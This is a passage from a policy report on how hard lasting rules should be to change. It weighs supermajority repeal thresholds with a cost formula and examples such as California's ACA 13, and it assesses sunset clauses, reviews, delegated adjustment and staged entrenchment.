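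The one to seven years in the table probably understate how long people have to live with a bad entrenched rule, because a delay can be measured only after a correction, and rules that nobody has corrected have no figure. Choosing failures as cases also overstates how likely a rule is to turn out badly.

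## Choosing how large a majority a change should need

Requiring more than a bare majority to repeal a rule protects good rules but also keeps bad ones in force longer. After so many slow corrections, a drafter might want to let a bare majority repeal anything, but that majority can also repeal a good rule, perhaps during a scare or just after an unusual election.

### Weighing the two errors

A simple formula puts both errors on one scale:

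C = p × h × D + (1 − p) × R × L

C is the expected cost of requiring a particular majority for repeal. The other letters are estimates the drafter has to make:

- *p* is the chance that the rule is wrong.
- *h* is the harm a wrong rule does each year.
- *D* is the number of years it takes to correct a wrong rule.
- *R* is the chance that a later majority repeals the rule although it is good.
- *L* is the total loss if that happens.

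The first term is the expected harm from keeping a bad rule too long, and the second is the expected harm from losing a good one. Suppose *h* is 1 and *L* is 10, so losing a good rule is as bad as living with a wrong one for ten years. Suppose also that a simple majority takes 2 years to correct a wrong rule and has a 50% chance of repealing a good one. The figures are 5 years and 25% for three fifths, and 12 years and 10% for two thirds. If *p* is 0.3, the expected harm under a simple majority is 0.3 × 1 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.1.

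| Inputs | Simple majority | Three fifths | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.75 | **2.1** |
| *p* = 0.3 | 4.1 | **3.25** | 4.3 |
| *p* = 0.6 | **3.2** | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| *p* = 0.3, with *h* doubled to 2 | **4.7** | 4.75 | 7.9 |
| *p* = 0.3, with *L* doubled to 20 | 7.6 | **5.0** | **5.0** |

The lowest cost in each row is in bold. With the original values of *h* and *L*, two thirds has the lowest cost when *p* is below about 0.18, three fifths when it is between 0.18 and 0.45, and a simple majority above that.

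These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *R* for any of the rules in this report. Still, the table shows that *p* matters most. It appears in both halves of the formula, so raising it increases the cost of a bad rule and reduces the cost of losing a good one. Doubling *h* or *L* at *p* = 0.3 only brings two of the options level or nearly level, but doubling *p* makes the cost of requiring two thirds more than twice that of a simple majority. *p* is also hard to estimate. Two sensible people could put it at 0.1 and 0.6 for the same new rule, and the first would then recommend a large majority and the second a small one.

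The next most important estimate is *D*, the delay, for the highest majority. At *p* = 0.3, if a two-thirds requirement delayed a correction by eight years instead of twelve, its cost would fall to 3.1 and it would be the best choice. The corrections in the previous section took one to seven years, but that range probably underestimates the delay.

### Decision costs

The reasoning behind the formula goes back to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work in the economic study of politics. They imagined people choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of later votes they would be on. Such people face two costs. External costs are those the group imposes on you by taking a decision you oppose. They fall as the required majority rises, reaching zero when everyone must agree. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement.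 They rise with the required majority, and especially steeply near unanimity, where each of the last few people can hold out for a better deal. The best majority minimizes the total of the two. Buchanan and Tullock saw no special reason to choose one half, and they expected the best majority to differ between kinds of decision.

A common objection to unanimity rules is that someone who blocks the repeal of a harmful law harms others, and requiring unanimity doesn't prevent that harm. In the formula, *h* and *D* measure this harm, so the formula is less favourable to high majorities than a simple reading of Buchanan and Tullock would be.

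Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, start from the problem that a constitution can't make the required majority depend on the costs and benefits of each reform, since these aren't known in advance. They compare several second-best designs, including one rule for everything, vetoes for the people affected, and separate rules for separate policy areas. Some American states use separate rules. Arizona requires 60% for ballot measures that approve taxes, and Utah requires two thirds for initiatives about hunting and other taking of wildlife. The drafter of a long rule can also set different majorities for different parts of the text, since its general principle and its numbers are unlikely to have the same *p*.

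### The cost of changing anything

Every change of law takes time and money, even when the new law is better, because people have to learn it, rewrite their plans and replace equipment. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, argues that these transition costs make simple majority rule wasteful more often than people realise. His argument does not depend on voters being angry or on a minority feeling strongly about the issue.

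Suppose a change in the law would gain 60 people $10 each and lose 40 people $10 each, and that adjusting to it would cost each person $3. The 60 vote for the change because they still come out $7 ahead, or $420 in total. The 40 lose $13 each, or $520 in total, so the group is $100 worse off. The majority weighs its gains against its own adjustment costs and ignores what the minority pays to adjust.

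Bargaining could prevent this. If the 40 paid the 60 a total of $450 to drop the proposal, each member of the majority would have $7.50 instead of $7, and each member of the minority would lose $11.25 instead of $13. Gilbert argues that the size of the majority the law requires doesn't matter much when such deals are easy. When they are hard, a supermajority rule is a second-best substitute. A two-thirds rule would block this change, since only 60 people support it.

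Requiring a high majority would also block good changes. If 60 people would each gain $10 from a change, 40 would each lose $10, and adjusting would cost everyone $1, the group would be $100 better off, but a threshold above 60 percent would still block the change. Gilbert calls a high majority second best because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. His argument gives more support to a high threshold where millions of strangers vote and can't negotiate than in a legislature whose members meet every day.

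The kind of transition cost also matters. Variable costs grow with the size of the change, while fixed costs stay the same. For example, shops have to reprogram their cash registers whether a sales tax rises by one point or by three, so three separate one-point increases mean paying for the reprogramming three times. Gilbert concludes that variable costs strengthen the case for entrenchment, while fixed costs weaken it, because they make one large correction better than several small ones, and entrenchment tends to produce small ones.

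### Why a high majority makes changes smaller

Gilbert's claim about small changes comes from an earlier paper, *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*. In its simplest example, the tax rate is 1% and three legislators would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. They could move to 10% by majority vote, since two of them prefer that to 1%. If they must all agree, the legislator who wants 2% will block 10%, so the rate can only move to about 2%. A larger majority has to include people who are nearly content with the existing law, and they won't vote for a large change.

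In a second example, seven voters are choosing a speed limit. Their ideal limits are 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 miles per hour, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The current limit is 35, which was set before opinion shifted.

| Votes needed | Limits that could replace 35 | Limits that can't change once adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | Above 35 and below 65 | 50 only |
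| 5 of 7 | Above 35 and below 55 | 45 to 55 |
| 6 of 7 | Above 35 and below 45 | 40 to 60 |

If a change needs six votes, the limit might rise to 44 and would then stay there, below the 50 that the middle voter wanted. Five voters would like it higher, but the voter who wants 40 refuses to go past 44.

This adds a cost that the formula leaves out, because the formula assumes that a correction ends the harm after *D* years. A correction that needs two thirds may remove only part of it. If half the harm continued for another twelve years, the two-thirds option at *p* = 0.3 would cost 6.1 instead of 4.3. In Gilbert's account, things are worse when opinion keeps moving the same way. After the three legislators raise the tax to 2%, their preferences shift to 3%, 11% and 21%. They raise it to 3%, but two of them are still dissatisfied, so the law is neither stable nor popular.

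Gilbert admits that systematic evidence is hard to find, since researchers would need to know every alternative that might have passed. He cites the Fifteenth Amendment, where the Senate approved a draft protecting the right to hold office as well as the vote, but only a milder text got through both houses. Brazil's seven amendments loosening its spending cap also fit the pattern of small changes. Germany's amendment of March 2025 does not, because a two-thirds majority exempted nearly all additional defence spending at once. Gilbert's model assumes that people vote on one issue at a time, whereas the German parties traded defence spending for infrastructure and climate money. Requiring a high majority may therefore encourage small changes when the vote is on a single question, and large packages when several parties each need something.

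The model also helps explain why similar thresholds can have very different effects. Amending Alabama's constitution takes 60% of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. Japan requires two thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters, which is only slightly harder. When Gilbert wrote, Alabama was amending its constitution about eight times a year, and Japan had never amended the one it adopted after the Second World War. He suggests that Alabamans may agree with one another more than Japanese people do, though he accepts that much else differs. *D* therefore depends on how divided people will be when somebody tries to change the rule, and a drafter who borrows a threshold from another country may find that it works differently.

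Smaller changes can be an advantage. *Rational Gridlock* (Baker and Gilbert, 2025) models advocates who propose reforms to institutions that can refuse them. The institutions reject some reforms that the median voter wants, but the risk of refusal also leads advocates to make proposals closer to what that voter prefers. Choosing the best design means weighing the reforms lost against the moderation gained.

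### Waiting until more is known

A drafter may expect to know more in a few years than today. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters when a decision is hard to undo, using the example of building on a wild valley. Building is close to irreversible, but a valley left alone can still be built on later. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can act on what they learn. A planner who simply compares average costs and benefits today will therefore build too readily.

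The same reasoning applies to entrenchment, which is hard but not impossible to reverse. Suppose *p* is still 0.3 and legislators first pass the rule as an ordinary law for two years, by the end of which everyone can see whether it works. They then repeal it if it is wrong and protect it with a two-thirds requirement if it is right. Assume a 10% chance of losing a good rule during the trial. The expected cost is 0.6 for two years of a possibly bad rule, 0.7 for the risk during the trial, and about 0.6 for the remaining risk afterwards. The total is about 1.9, compared with 3.25 for the best choice available on the first day.

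The gain from waiting depends on learning something and on being able to entrench the rule later. If the two years settle nothing and the legislators still choose three fifths, waiting leaves them about 4.4 worse off. The American drys had reason to hurry in 1917, since the next census was due to weaken them. But a majority that hurries because it expects to shrink also gives everybody else a reason to doubt the rule.

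Sometimes the irreversible harm comes from losing the rule. If a law protects the valley, entrenching it keeps options open, because a single careless repeal can close them for good. In the formula, this means a large *L*. If *L* is 50 instead of 10 and *p* is still 0.3, the loss is 18.1 with a simple majority, 10.25 with three fifths and 7.1 with two thirds. Drafters who appeal to the value of keeping options open therefore have to say which of the two mistakes would be irreversible.

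A rule can also become wrong because circumstances change, even if nobody changes their mind. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, call this drift. In their model, a legislature that needs a supermajority copes with drift much better when an agency has the independence to adjust policy. People often criticise supermajority rules and agency independence separately, but each offsets some of the other's faults. Expiry dates are another way to correct rules early without lowering the required majority.

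### Control by detail and frequent amendment

Mila Versteeg, a law professor, and Emily Zackin, a political scientist, argue that a constitution can constrain the powerful without being hard to change. Most democratic constitutions, including those of the American states, are long, specific and frequently amended. Their detail leaves judges and officials less room for interpretation than a short, vague text that hardly anyone can amend. If judges or officials still find a way around the text, voters can add a clause to stop them.

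American states have long followed this approach. Dinan (2014), in *Policy Provisions in State Constitutions*, notes that states kept policy details in their constitutions and added more over half a century, even though nearly all scholars disapproved. The tax limits in California and Colorado work this way. For example, voters can repeal California's new ban on wealth taxes, but legislators can't.

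This suggests a choice that the formula leaves out, since it has only one *D* and one *R*. A rule can be hard for officials to change but easy for voters to change. That suits rules that officials have the strongest reason to weaken, but it suits minority rights much less, because voters themselves may threaten those rights.

Easy amendment has other drawbacks. Detail accumulates, and a clause that made sense alone can clash with later ones, as happened in California when an extra dollar of revenue created $1.60 of obligations. Powerful people can also use easy amendment if they can pay for the campaign. Gilbert adds that many constitutions are unpopular even though people amend them often. He cites Versteeg's own survey research, which found generally no connection between what constitutions contain and what the public wants. He thinks this is because people amend constitutions in small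 steps, but the finding still casts doubt on the idea that frequent amendment keeps a constitution close to what citizens want.

The founders made the US Constitution hard to amend so that factions could not capture it. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the same obstacles stop a majority from imposing new limits on the government. They predict that amendments will pass only when almost everyone agrees, or when the people who would lose are too scattered to resist.

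### Should a barrier need the majority it imposes?

Proposition 13 needed only a simple majority in 1978 and won 65%, just short of the two thirds it requires for local special taxes. In November 2025, local voters in California passed seven of eight general taxes, which needed only a simple majority, but 47.1% of special taxes, according to the California State Treasurer. One would expect a gap in this direction if a higher threshold blocks more taxes, but the numbers are small, and voters may like some kinds of tax more than others.

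The formula gives one reason to match the two majorities. A rule that barely passes has less evidence that it is sound than one with wide support. If *p* is 0.6 for the rule that barely passed, requiring a two-thirds majority to change it costs 7.6, compared with 2.1 if wide support means that *p* is 0.1. Prohibition shows that wide support is weak evidence, but it is better than none. Gilbert gives another reason. In the speed-limit example with six votes needed, any limit from 40 to 60 is permanent once adopted, so the people who write the rule have far more power than those who come later. That gives interest groups a strong incentive to write their advantages into such rules.

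California came close to voting on a matching requirement, which the legislature proposed in September 2023 as Assembly Constitutional Amendment 13 (ACA 13). Under its text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*, an initiative that raised the share of votes needed for any state or local measure would itself have had to win that share. For example, an initiative to require a two-thirds vote would have needed two thirds of the vote to pass. Oregon has had a similar rule since 1998.

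Supporters, including the state's largest unions, said that ACA 13 would stop a minority from giving itself a veto. The California Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, objected that it was one-sided, because voters could still lower a threshold by simple majority through an initiative, but in practice only the legislature could offer them an increase on the same terms. The Roundtable was right about the legislature. ACA 13 covered only initiatives, so the legislature could have gone on proposing higher thresholds that needed a simple majority to pass. ACA 13 would have raised the threshold for some measures, yet it needed only a simple majority itself. It also didn't cover votes within the legislature, so an initiative could still have imposed a two-thirds rule on legislators by a simple majority.

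Its timing was also partisan. ACA 13 would have applied to initiatives on the same ballot, and business groups had just qualified one requiring a two-thirds vote for many taxes. In June 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously removed that initiative from the ballot, ruling that it would revise the constitution rather than amend it, which an initiative may not do. The legislature then moved ACA 13 to the 2026 ballot. In April 2026 a new two-thirds initiative from the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association qualified. According to Ballotpedia's *California Secretary of State certifies first ballot initiatives of the 2026 cycle*, that initiative would itself have needed two thirds of the vote if ACA 13 passed.

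Voters never had to decide, because the June deal replaced both measures with Proposition 43. The California Legislature withdrew ACA 13 through a resolution, *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 21* (2026). The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association called ACA 13 a "poison pill" in a joint press release, *Taxpayers Win in Sacramento with Unprecedented Support for Two-Thirds Vote Requirement* (2026). Because the legislature had proposed Proposition 43, ACA 13 would not have applied to it anyway. Proposition 43 failed to win even a simple majority.

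The deal is a good example of the bargaining that Gilbert thinks can replace a supermajority. It was possible because a 2014 law lets sponsors withdraw a qualified initiative up to 131 days before the election. Packham (2026), in *Legislature Cuts Deal With Vote Threshold Proponents*, reports that sponsors have done so 14 times, five of them in the 2024 cycle. He works for an association of local service districts, which had supported ACA 13. The deal removed the threat to taxes that voters had already approved, the part of the initiative most likely to cause heavy transition costs. But only organised groups negotiated, and nobody defended any interests they didn't share.

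Colorado has gone beyond matching by requiring 55% of the vote for most additions to its constitution but only a simple majority for removals. The higher bar filters out some weak proposals, which should lower *p*, and the lower bar keeps *D* short for those that pass. The drawback is that a right added with 55% of the vote can be removed with just over 50%.

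## Making a lasting rule correctable: expiry dates, reviews and adjustable numbers

Colorado's 55% requirement can filter out a weak provision only on the day of the vote. If a provision turns out badly later, somebody still has to notice and win enough votes to change it. Drafters can make that easier by giving a rule an expiry date, ordering a review, letting a named body adjust its numbers, allowing amendments in one direction only, or entrenching the rule in stages. Each device lowers the risk of one mistake but adds some risk of another.

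### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes the simplest version, which ends the rule without any review and suits emergency powers. Other versions set a trial period, criteria for judging the rule, and the vote needed to extend it.

A law normally stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. With a sunset clause, it expires unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it. In the US Congress, where a committee chair or forty-one senators can often block a bill, a minority can therefore end a law that most members want to keep.

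In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale to civilians of certain semi-automatic firearms and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted those that people already owned. To get the ban passed, its sponsors agreed that it would expire after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun makers' allies then turned against the bill, which failed 90 to 8, and the ban lapsed that September. The House passed a new ban in 2022, but the Senate did not.

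People still dispute whether the lapse corrected a mistake. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, concluded in 2004 that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. Millions of older magazines were still in circulation, and manufacturers were selling similar guns without the banned features. Supporters reply that ten years was too short for the old stock to run down. The ban expired before there was enough evidence to settle the question, and restoring it requires a new majority in Congress, which supporters haven't found in more than twenty years.

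Sunsets can also fail because legislators renew nearly everything. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, which reassured doubters, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review that never happens. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, cites a finding that Idaho's legislature usually renewed expiring laws with little debate. Congress also has a reason to put expiry dates on tax cuts that is unrelated to learning whether a law works. According to *Lasting Legislation*, an article critical of sunsets, budget rules favour temporary cuts because their cost looks lower.

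### The cyber law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has extended it through stopgap funding bills, most recently until 11 December 2026. That was still the expiry date on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

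A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support one only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His concern may be fair, but it is a different subject. Others have also used the expiry date to advance other measures. A draft federal AI bill of June 2026 combined an extension of the cyber law with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

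The deadline was meant to make Congress reconsider the law, but Congress has mostly argued about whether to renew it. The practical damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, but that uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also said the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He would like Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years to allow time to update its definitions for AI, for instance to cover attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. The House has included a ten-year extension with some updates in its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version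 by early November.

A drafter can soften the effect of a law's expiry by letting existing permissions continue. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications, expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and that the director of national intelligence testified that there had been no substantial decline. This gives Congress nine more months to debate whether agents should need a warrant to search the material for Americans' messages, but it also removes much of the pressure to decide.

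The formula for choosing a majority can show when a sunset is worth the risk. With the original inputs, a 30% chance that a rule is wrong and a two-thirds requirement, cutting the life of a wrong rule from twelve years to six would reduce the expected loss by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Each extra percentage point in the chance of losing a good rule adds 0.7 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.07, so the sunset is worth having if it raises that chance by less than about 26 points. A law that a bare majority can renew should easily stay under that limit, but one that needs sixty senators every few years might not.

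### Better laws or bargaining chips

The evidence that sunset clauses help bills pass is well known but not strong. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the Congress of 2007–2008. Sponsors may add a sunset when a bill is in trouble, which would bias a simple comparison of bills with and without sunsets. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator has, assuming that it influences whether a bill includes a sunset but doesn't otherwise affect the bill's chances. They estimated an average effect of 60% on the chance of passing, and about 20% for the bills that had sunsets. If these are percentage points, the first figure is hard to believe for a typical bill, since only about one in 25 becomes law. A legislator's number of children may also be correlated with age, religion or party, any of which could affect a bill's chances.

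Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, note that nobody had prospectively tested whether adding a sunset clause changes people's support for a bill. They suggest that sunsets affect whether the parties reach the compromises needed to pass a law. If so, a sunset used as a bargaining chip can still do some good, because without it there might be no law to improve later.

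There is more evidence on American states, which have used sunsets regularly since Colorado's law of 1976. Most early laws put agencies, rather than individual rules, up for renewal. The economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, see this as a way for legislatures to influence agencies that the governor would otherwise dominate. A threat to let an agency expire is more credible than a threat to abolish it. In a follow-up study, Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) link sunsets mainly to part-time legislatures.

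The benefits of sunset laws faded, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The first reviews probably cleared out agencies of little value, but the surviving agencies learned how to get through them and the process became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits. The Cicero Institute promotes sunsets, but its *New Research*, which summarises a paper in the Journal of Regulatory Economics, concludes that a sunset works only if expiry is a credible threat and the legislature can carry out real reviews.

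Expiry dates may work better on rules than on agencies. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions reduced the level of regulation more than any other kind of review, though it doesn't show that the rules removed were the bad ones. The Mercatus Center sees no evidence that accidental expiry is a significant problem. But in 2019 Idaho's entire administrative code lapsed after the legislature adjourned without passing the annual bill that renewed it, and the governor had to reissue the rules he wanted to keep.

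Sunset dates seem to have worked as intended in two programmes. Oregon passed a law in 2009 under which nearly all its tax credits expire every six years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) reports that after a study of 18 expiring credits in 2011, legislators dropped some that few people used and redesigned others. They expected the changes to one renewable energy credit to save $20 million in two years and far more later. In Texas a permanent commission reviews agencies before their expiry dates. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) estimates the savings at $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission, though these figures reveal little about the quality of what remained. In both states somebody studied each item before the vote, and the items were small enough for legislators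 to drop one. This is much harder to do with a single large law that thousands of companies rely on.

### Reviews without an expiry date

A review clause orders somebody to examine a rule at a set date. The rule stays in force unless somebody changes it, so a good rule can't lapse by accident. The usual failure is a report that leads to no change. Frazier cites a count in which nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier takes this as a sign that first versions are usually faulty, but "clarified" includes very small edits, and agencies may have chosen to review the rules they already meant to change.

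In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), Schrepel examined how well the European Union had prepared its digital laws for revision. He assessed eight acts adopted between 2022 and 2024, on subjects from online platforms to computer chips and AI, against fourteen criteria. Three criteria cover monitoring, such as whether regulators must collect data, and three cover what prompts a change, such as a fixed timetable. Four cover what can change and by what procedure, and four cover who learns from experience and who may propose revisions. The table combines his main results with the counts in his shorter essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025).

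| Feature | Result for the eight acts |
|---|---|
| Duty to collect data on the law's effects | About three quarters of them |
| Reviews on a set timetable | Nearly all, mostly every three to five years |
| Real-time monitoring | One, the Digital Services Act |
| Defined indicators to guide revision | Two, the Chips Act and the AI Act |
| Wording such as "where appropriate" that makes action optional | Six |
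| Who can start a revision | Only the European Commission, in all eight |

Schrepel concludes that the EU has built ways to notice problems but few that force anyone to respond. His finding about timetables and triggers is useful to drafters, since a measurable trigger is easy to add. His finding about the Commission is a weaker criticism than it may seem, because the same is normally true of every EU law. Schrepel coded legal texts and not their results, so a law that meets more of his criteria may not change more often.

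He also describes a problem that no review timetable would have fixed. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, such as medical diagnosis. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. They could do this fairly easily because the act had not yet passed. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to rebuild the central idea of a law already in force.

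### Letting a named body make the change

The European Commission can amend non-essential parts of an EU law, such as a technical annex, without full legislation. It does this through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block by objecting. Schrepel would keep basic rights and liability in the main law and put technical thresholds, including the computing thresholds in AI laws, where the Commission can change them. The Volstead Act's alcohol limit shows the benefit of separating thresholds from basic rules.

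A body with the power to adjust a number may not use it. US Treasury regulations from 1972 required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Treasury could have raised the figure without asking Congress, but kept it for more than fifty years, while inflation brought the equivalent sum to over $70,000. Banks therefore reported far more ordinary transactions than the rule originally covered. An agency under pressure from industry can also use this power to weaken a rule with little public notice. A legislative veto helps prevent hasty changes, but doesn't make an agency update an outdated number.

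*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends revision as the default for new technologies. It draws on work by the American law professor Jonathan Wiener, who has treated regulation as a kind of technology. Regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing, so they should plan periodic reviews and update the rule as they learn, an approach known as planned adaptive regulation. Where extreme harm is possible, the paper also recommends measures such as working through scenarios in advance, rather than waiting to learn from a catastrophe.

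The paper also warns that the people a rule governs may react by evading it or organising against it. Scheduled revisions carry the same risk, because a company that knows the regulator will revisit a limit in three years has a reason to lobby then, and perhaps to control what evidence the regulator sees. Schrepel also worries that a rule officials can change too freely threatens legal certainty. One protection is for the regulator to record in advance what it expects to happen. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes writing reviews into a rule to compare its original assumptions with later results. These reviews would be nonbinding, so the regulator would have to explain a failed prediction but could still keep the rule.

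### Numbers that can move

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a successful example of a rule with adjustable numbers. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Under Article 2, the parties can tighten the schedule for a substance already on the treaty's list. Expert panels report at least every four years, and the parties then try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it again.

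The parties used this power quickly. In 1990 they changed the target from halving CFCs to ending them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. But adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country must ratify. It took fifteen years for every party to ratify the Beijing amendment of 1999.

Some of this success is hard to copy, because few companies made CFCs, substitutes were becoming available, and rich countries paid into a fund for poorer ones. The adjustment power also covered only the listed chemicals. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and adding them to the treaty took a full amendment in 2016. As with the first draft of the AI Act, the rule's numbers could be changed faster than its scope.

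The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Its formula covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or had voted in that year's presidential election. Congress added 1968 data in 1970 and 1972 data in 1975. It then renewed the approval requirement in 1982 and 2006, each time for 25 years, without updating the formula.

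Congress compiled about 15,000 pages of evidence for the 2006 renewal of the Voting Rights Act, and the Senate passed it 98 to 0. But Congress kept the old formula for deciding which places were covered, since a new one would have meant choosing which states to add and which to release. The House rejected by a wide margin an amendment that would have based coverage on turnout in the three most recent presidential elections. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it relied on decades-old conditions. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress had good evidence that discrimination was still concentrated in the places covered. The requirement for federal approval of voting changes remains in the statute, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere, and Congress has not agreed on a replacement.

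The expiry dates did not force Congress to update the data, because renewing the old list was easier than agreeing on a new one. Automatic updates based on turnout would have avoided this, but they might have released the wrong places, because turnout can be low for reasons unrelated to discrimination and high where discrimination continues. Before making a number update automatically, drafters should check that what it measures will still track the harm after people's behaviour has changed.

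### Amendments in one direction

Proposition 24, California's privacy initiative of November 2020, lets the legislature amend it without going back to the voters. An amendment needs a simple majority of each house and the governor's signature, and it must be "consistent with and further[]" the initiative's purpose of protecting consumers' privacy. The sponsors wanted legislators to be able to update the law as technology changed, but not to weaken it under pressure from business. The legislature has since used this power to add data about brain activity to the law's list of sensitive information.

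The legislature first decides whether an amendment furthers the purpose, and a court decides if somebody sues. The California Supreme Court dealt with similar wording in *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), about an insurance initiative that voters had passed in 1988. Legislators had exempted one kind of insurance and declared that this furthered the initiative's purpose. The court said it would uphold an amendment if any reasonable reading of it furthered the purpose, but found no such reading of this one.

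The test is easy to apply when an amendment adds or removes a right, but much harder when privacy conflicts with something else, such as detecting fraud, or when one part of privacy conflicts with another. Proposition 24's statement of purpose adds to the difficulty, because legislators must consider the effect on business and innovation but may not weaken privacy. Stating a law's purpose more narrowly leaves judges less discretion but may block sensible corrections.

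A one-way rule also allows for only one kind of original error, too little protection. One of Schrepel's criteria is whether a law can be changed in both directions, since a law that officials can only tighten risks becoming too strict, and one they can only loosen risks capture by the companies it regulates. If part of the privacy law proves needlessly costly, legislators have to show that easing it helps privacy or ask the voters, who can approve the change by simple majority. This is a real burden, but much lighter than a two-thirds requirement.

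None of this helps if the state isn't ready to enforce the law. The new privacy agency missed its deadline for writing rules, and a court delayed their enforcement, though an appeals court reversed the delay in 2024. Frazier suggests a sunrise clause, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator shows it has the staff to enforce it. That would prevent arbitrary early enforcement, but opponents could then block the law by refusing to fund the regulator.

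### Entrenching in stages

A rule can also start out changeable by simple majority and become harder to change each time legislators renew it. For example, repeal might take a simple majority during the first four years, 55% after one renewal, three fifths after a second and two thirds after a third. Frazier mentions a related idea, that drafters can vary the vote needed for an extension. A legislature that can't bind its successors would need to put this schedule in a constitution.

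Nevada voters must approve a constitutional initiative at two general elections in a row before it takes effect. In 2022 about 53% approved a measure for open primaries and ranked-choice voting, but in 2024 about 53% rejected it. If one approval had been enough, the 2022 vote would have put the measure in the constitution.

The argument for gradual entrenchment is that each renewal is evidence that the rule is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the review. In the table, the rule starts with a 30% chance of being wrong. A serious review drops 60% of wrong rules, and a routine one drops 10%. Both drop 5% of good rules.

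| Stage | Chance that the rule is wrong, serious reviews | Chance that the rule is wrong, routine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% |
| After one renewal | 15% | 29% |
| After two | 7% | 28% |
| After three | 3% | 27% |

With serious reviews, a two-thirds requirement is reasonable by the third renewal, because the chance of error is then below the threshold of about 18% given by the earlier formula. With routine reviews, the same schedule would give two-thirds protection to a rule that is nearly as doubtful as on the first day. Even with serious reviews, about 14% of good rules would fail at one of the three renewals.

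Renewal votes can also mislead when a rule benefits people financially, as Proposition 13 does, because people may vote to keep it as much because they rely on it as because it works well. Opponents will fight hardest just before the threshold rises, and could hold up a late renewal to win concessions, as has happened with the cyber law. A drafter could reduce both problems by making the higher threshold depend on a published evaluation as well as on the vote.

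The table lists these devices together with the escape clause, which Germany used in its debt brake.

| Device | Error it guards against | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A bad rule surviving because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it | A good rule dying in a stalemate, or legislators trading its renewal for something unrelated |
| Review clause | Nobody noticing that a rule has failed | Reports that nobody acts on |
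| Delegated adjustment | Outdated details waiting for full legislation | Neglect by the body in charge, or quiet weakening under pressure |
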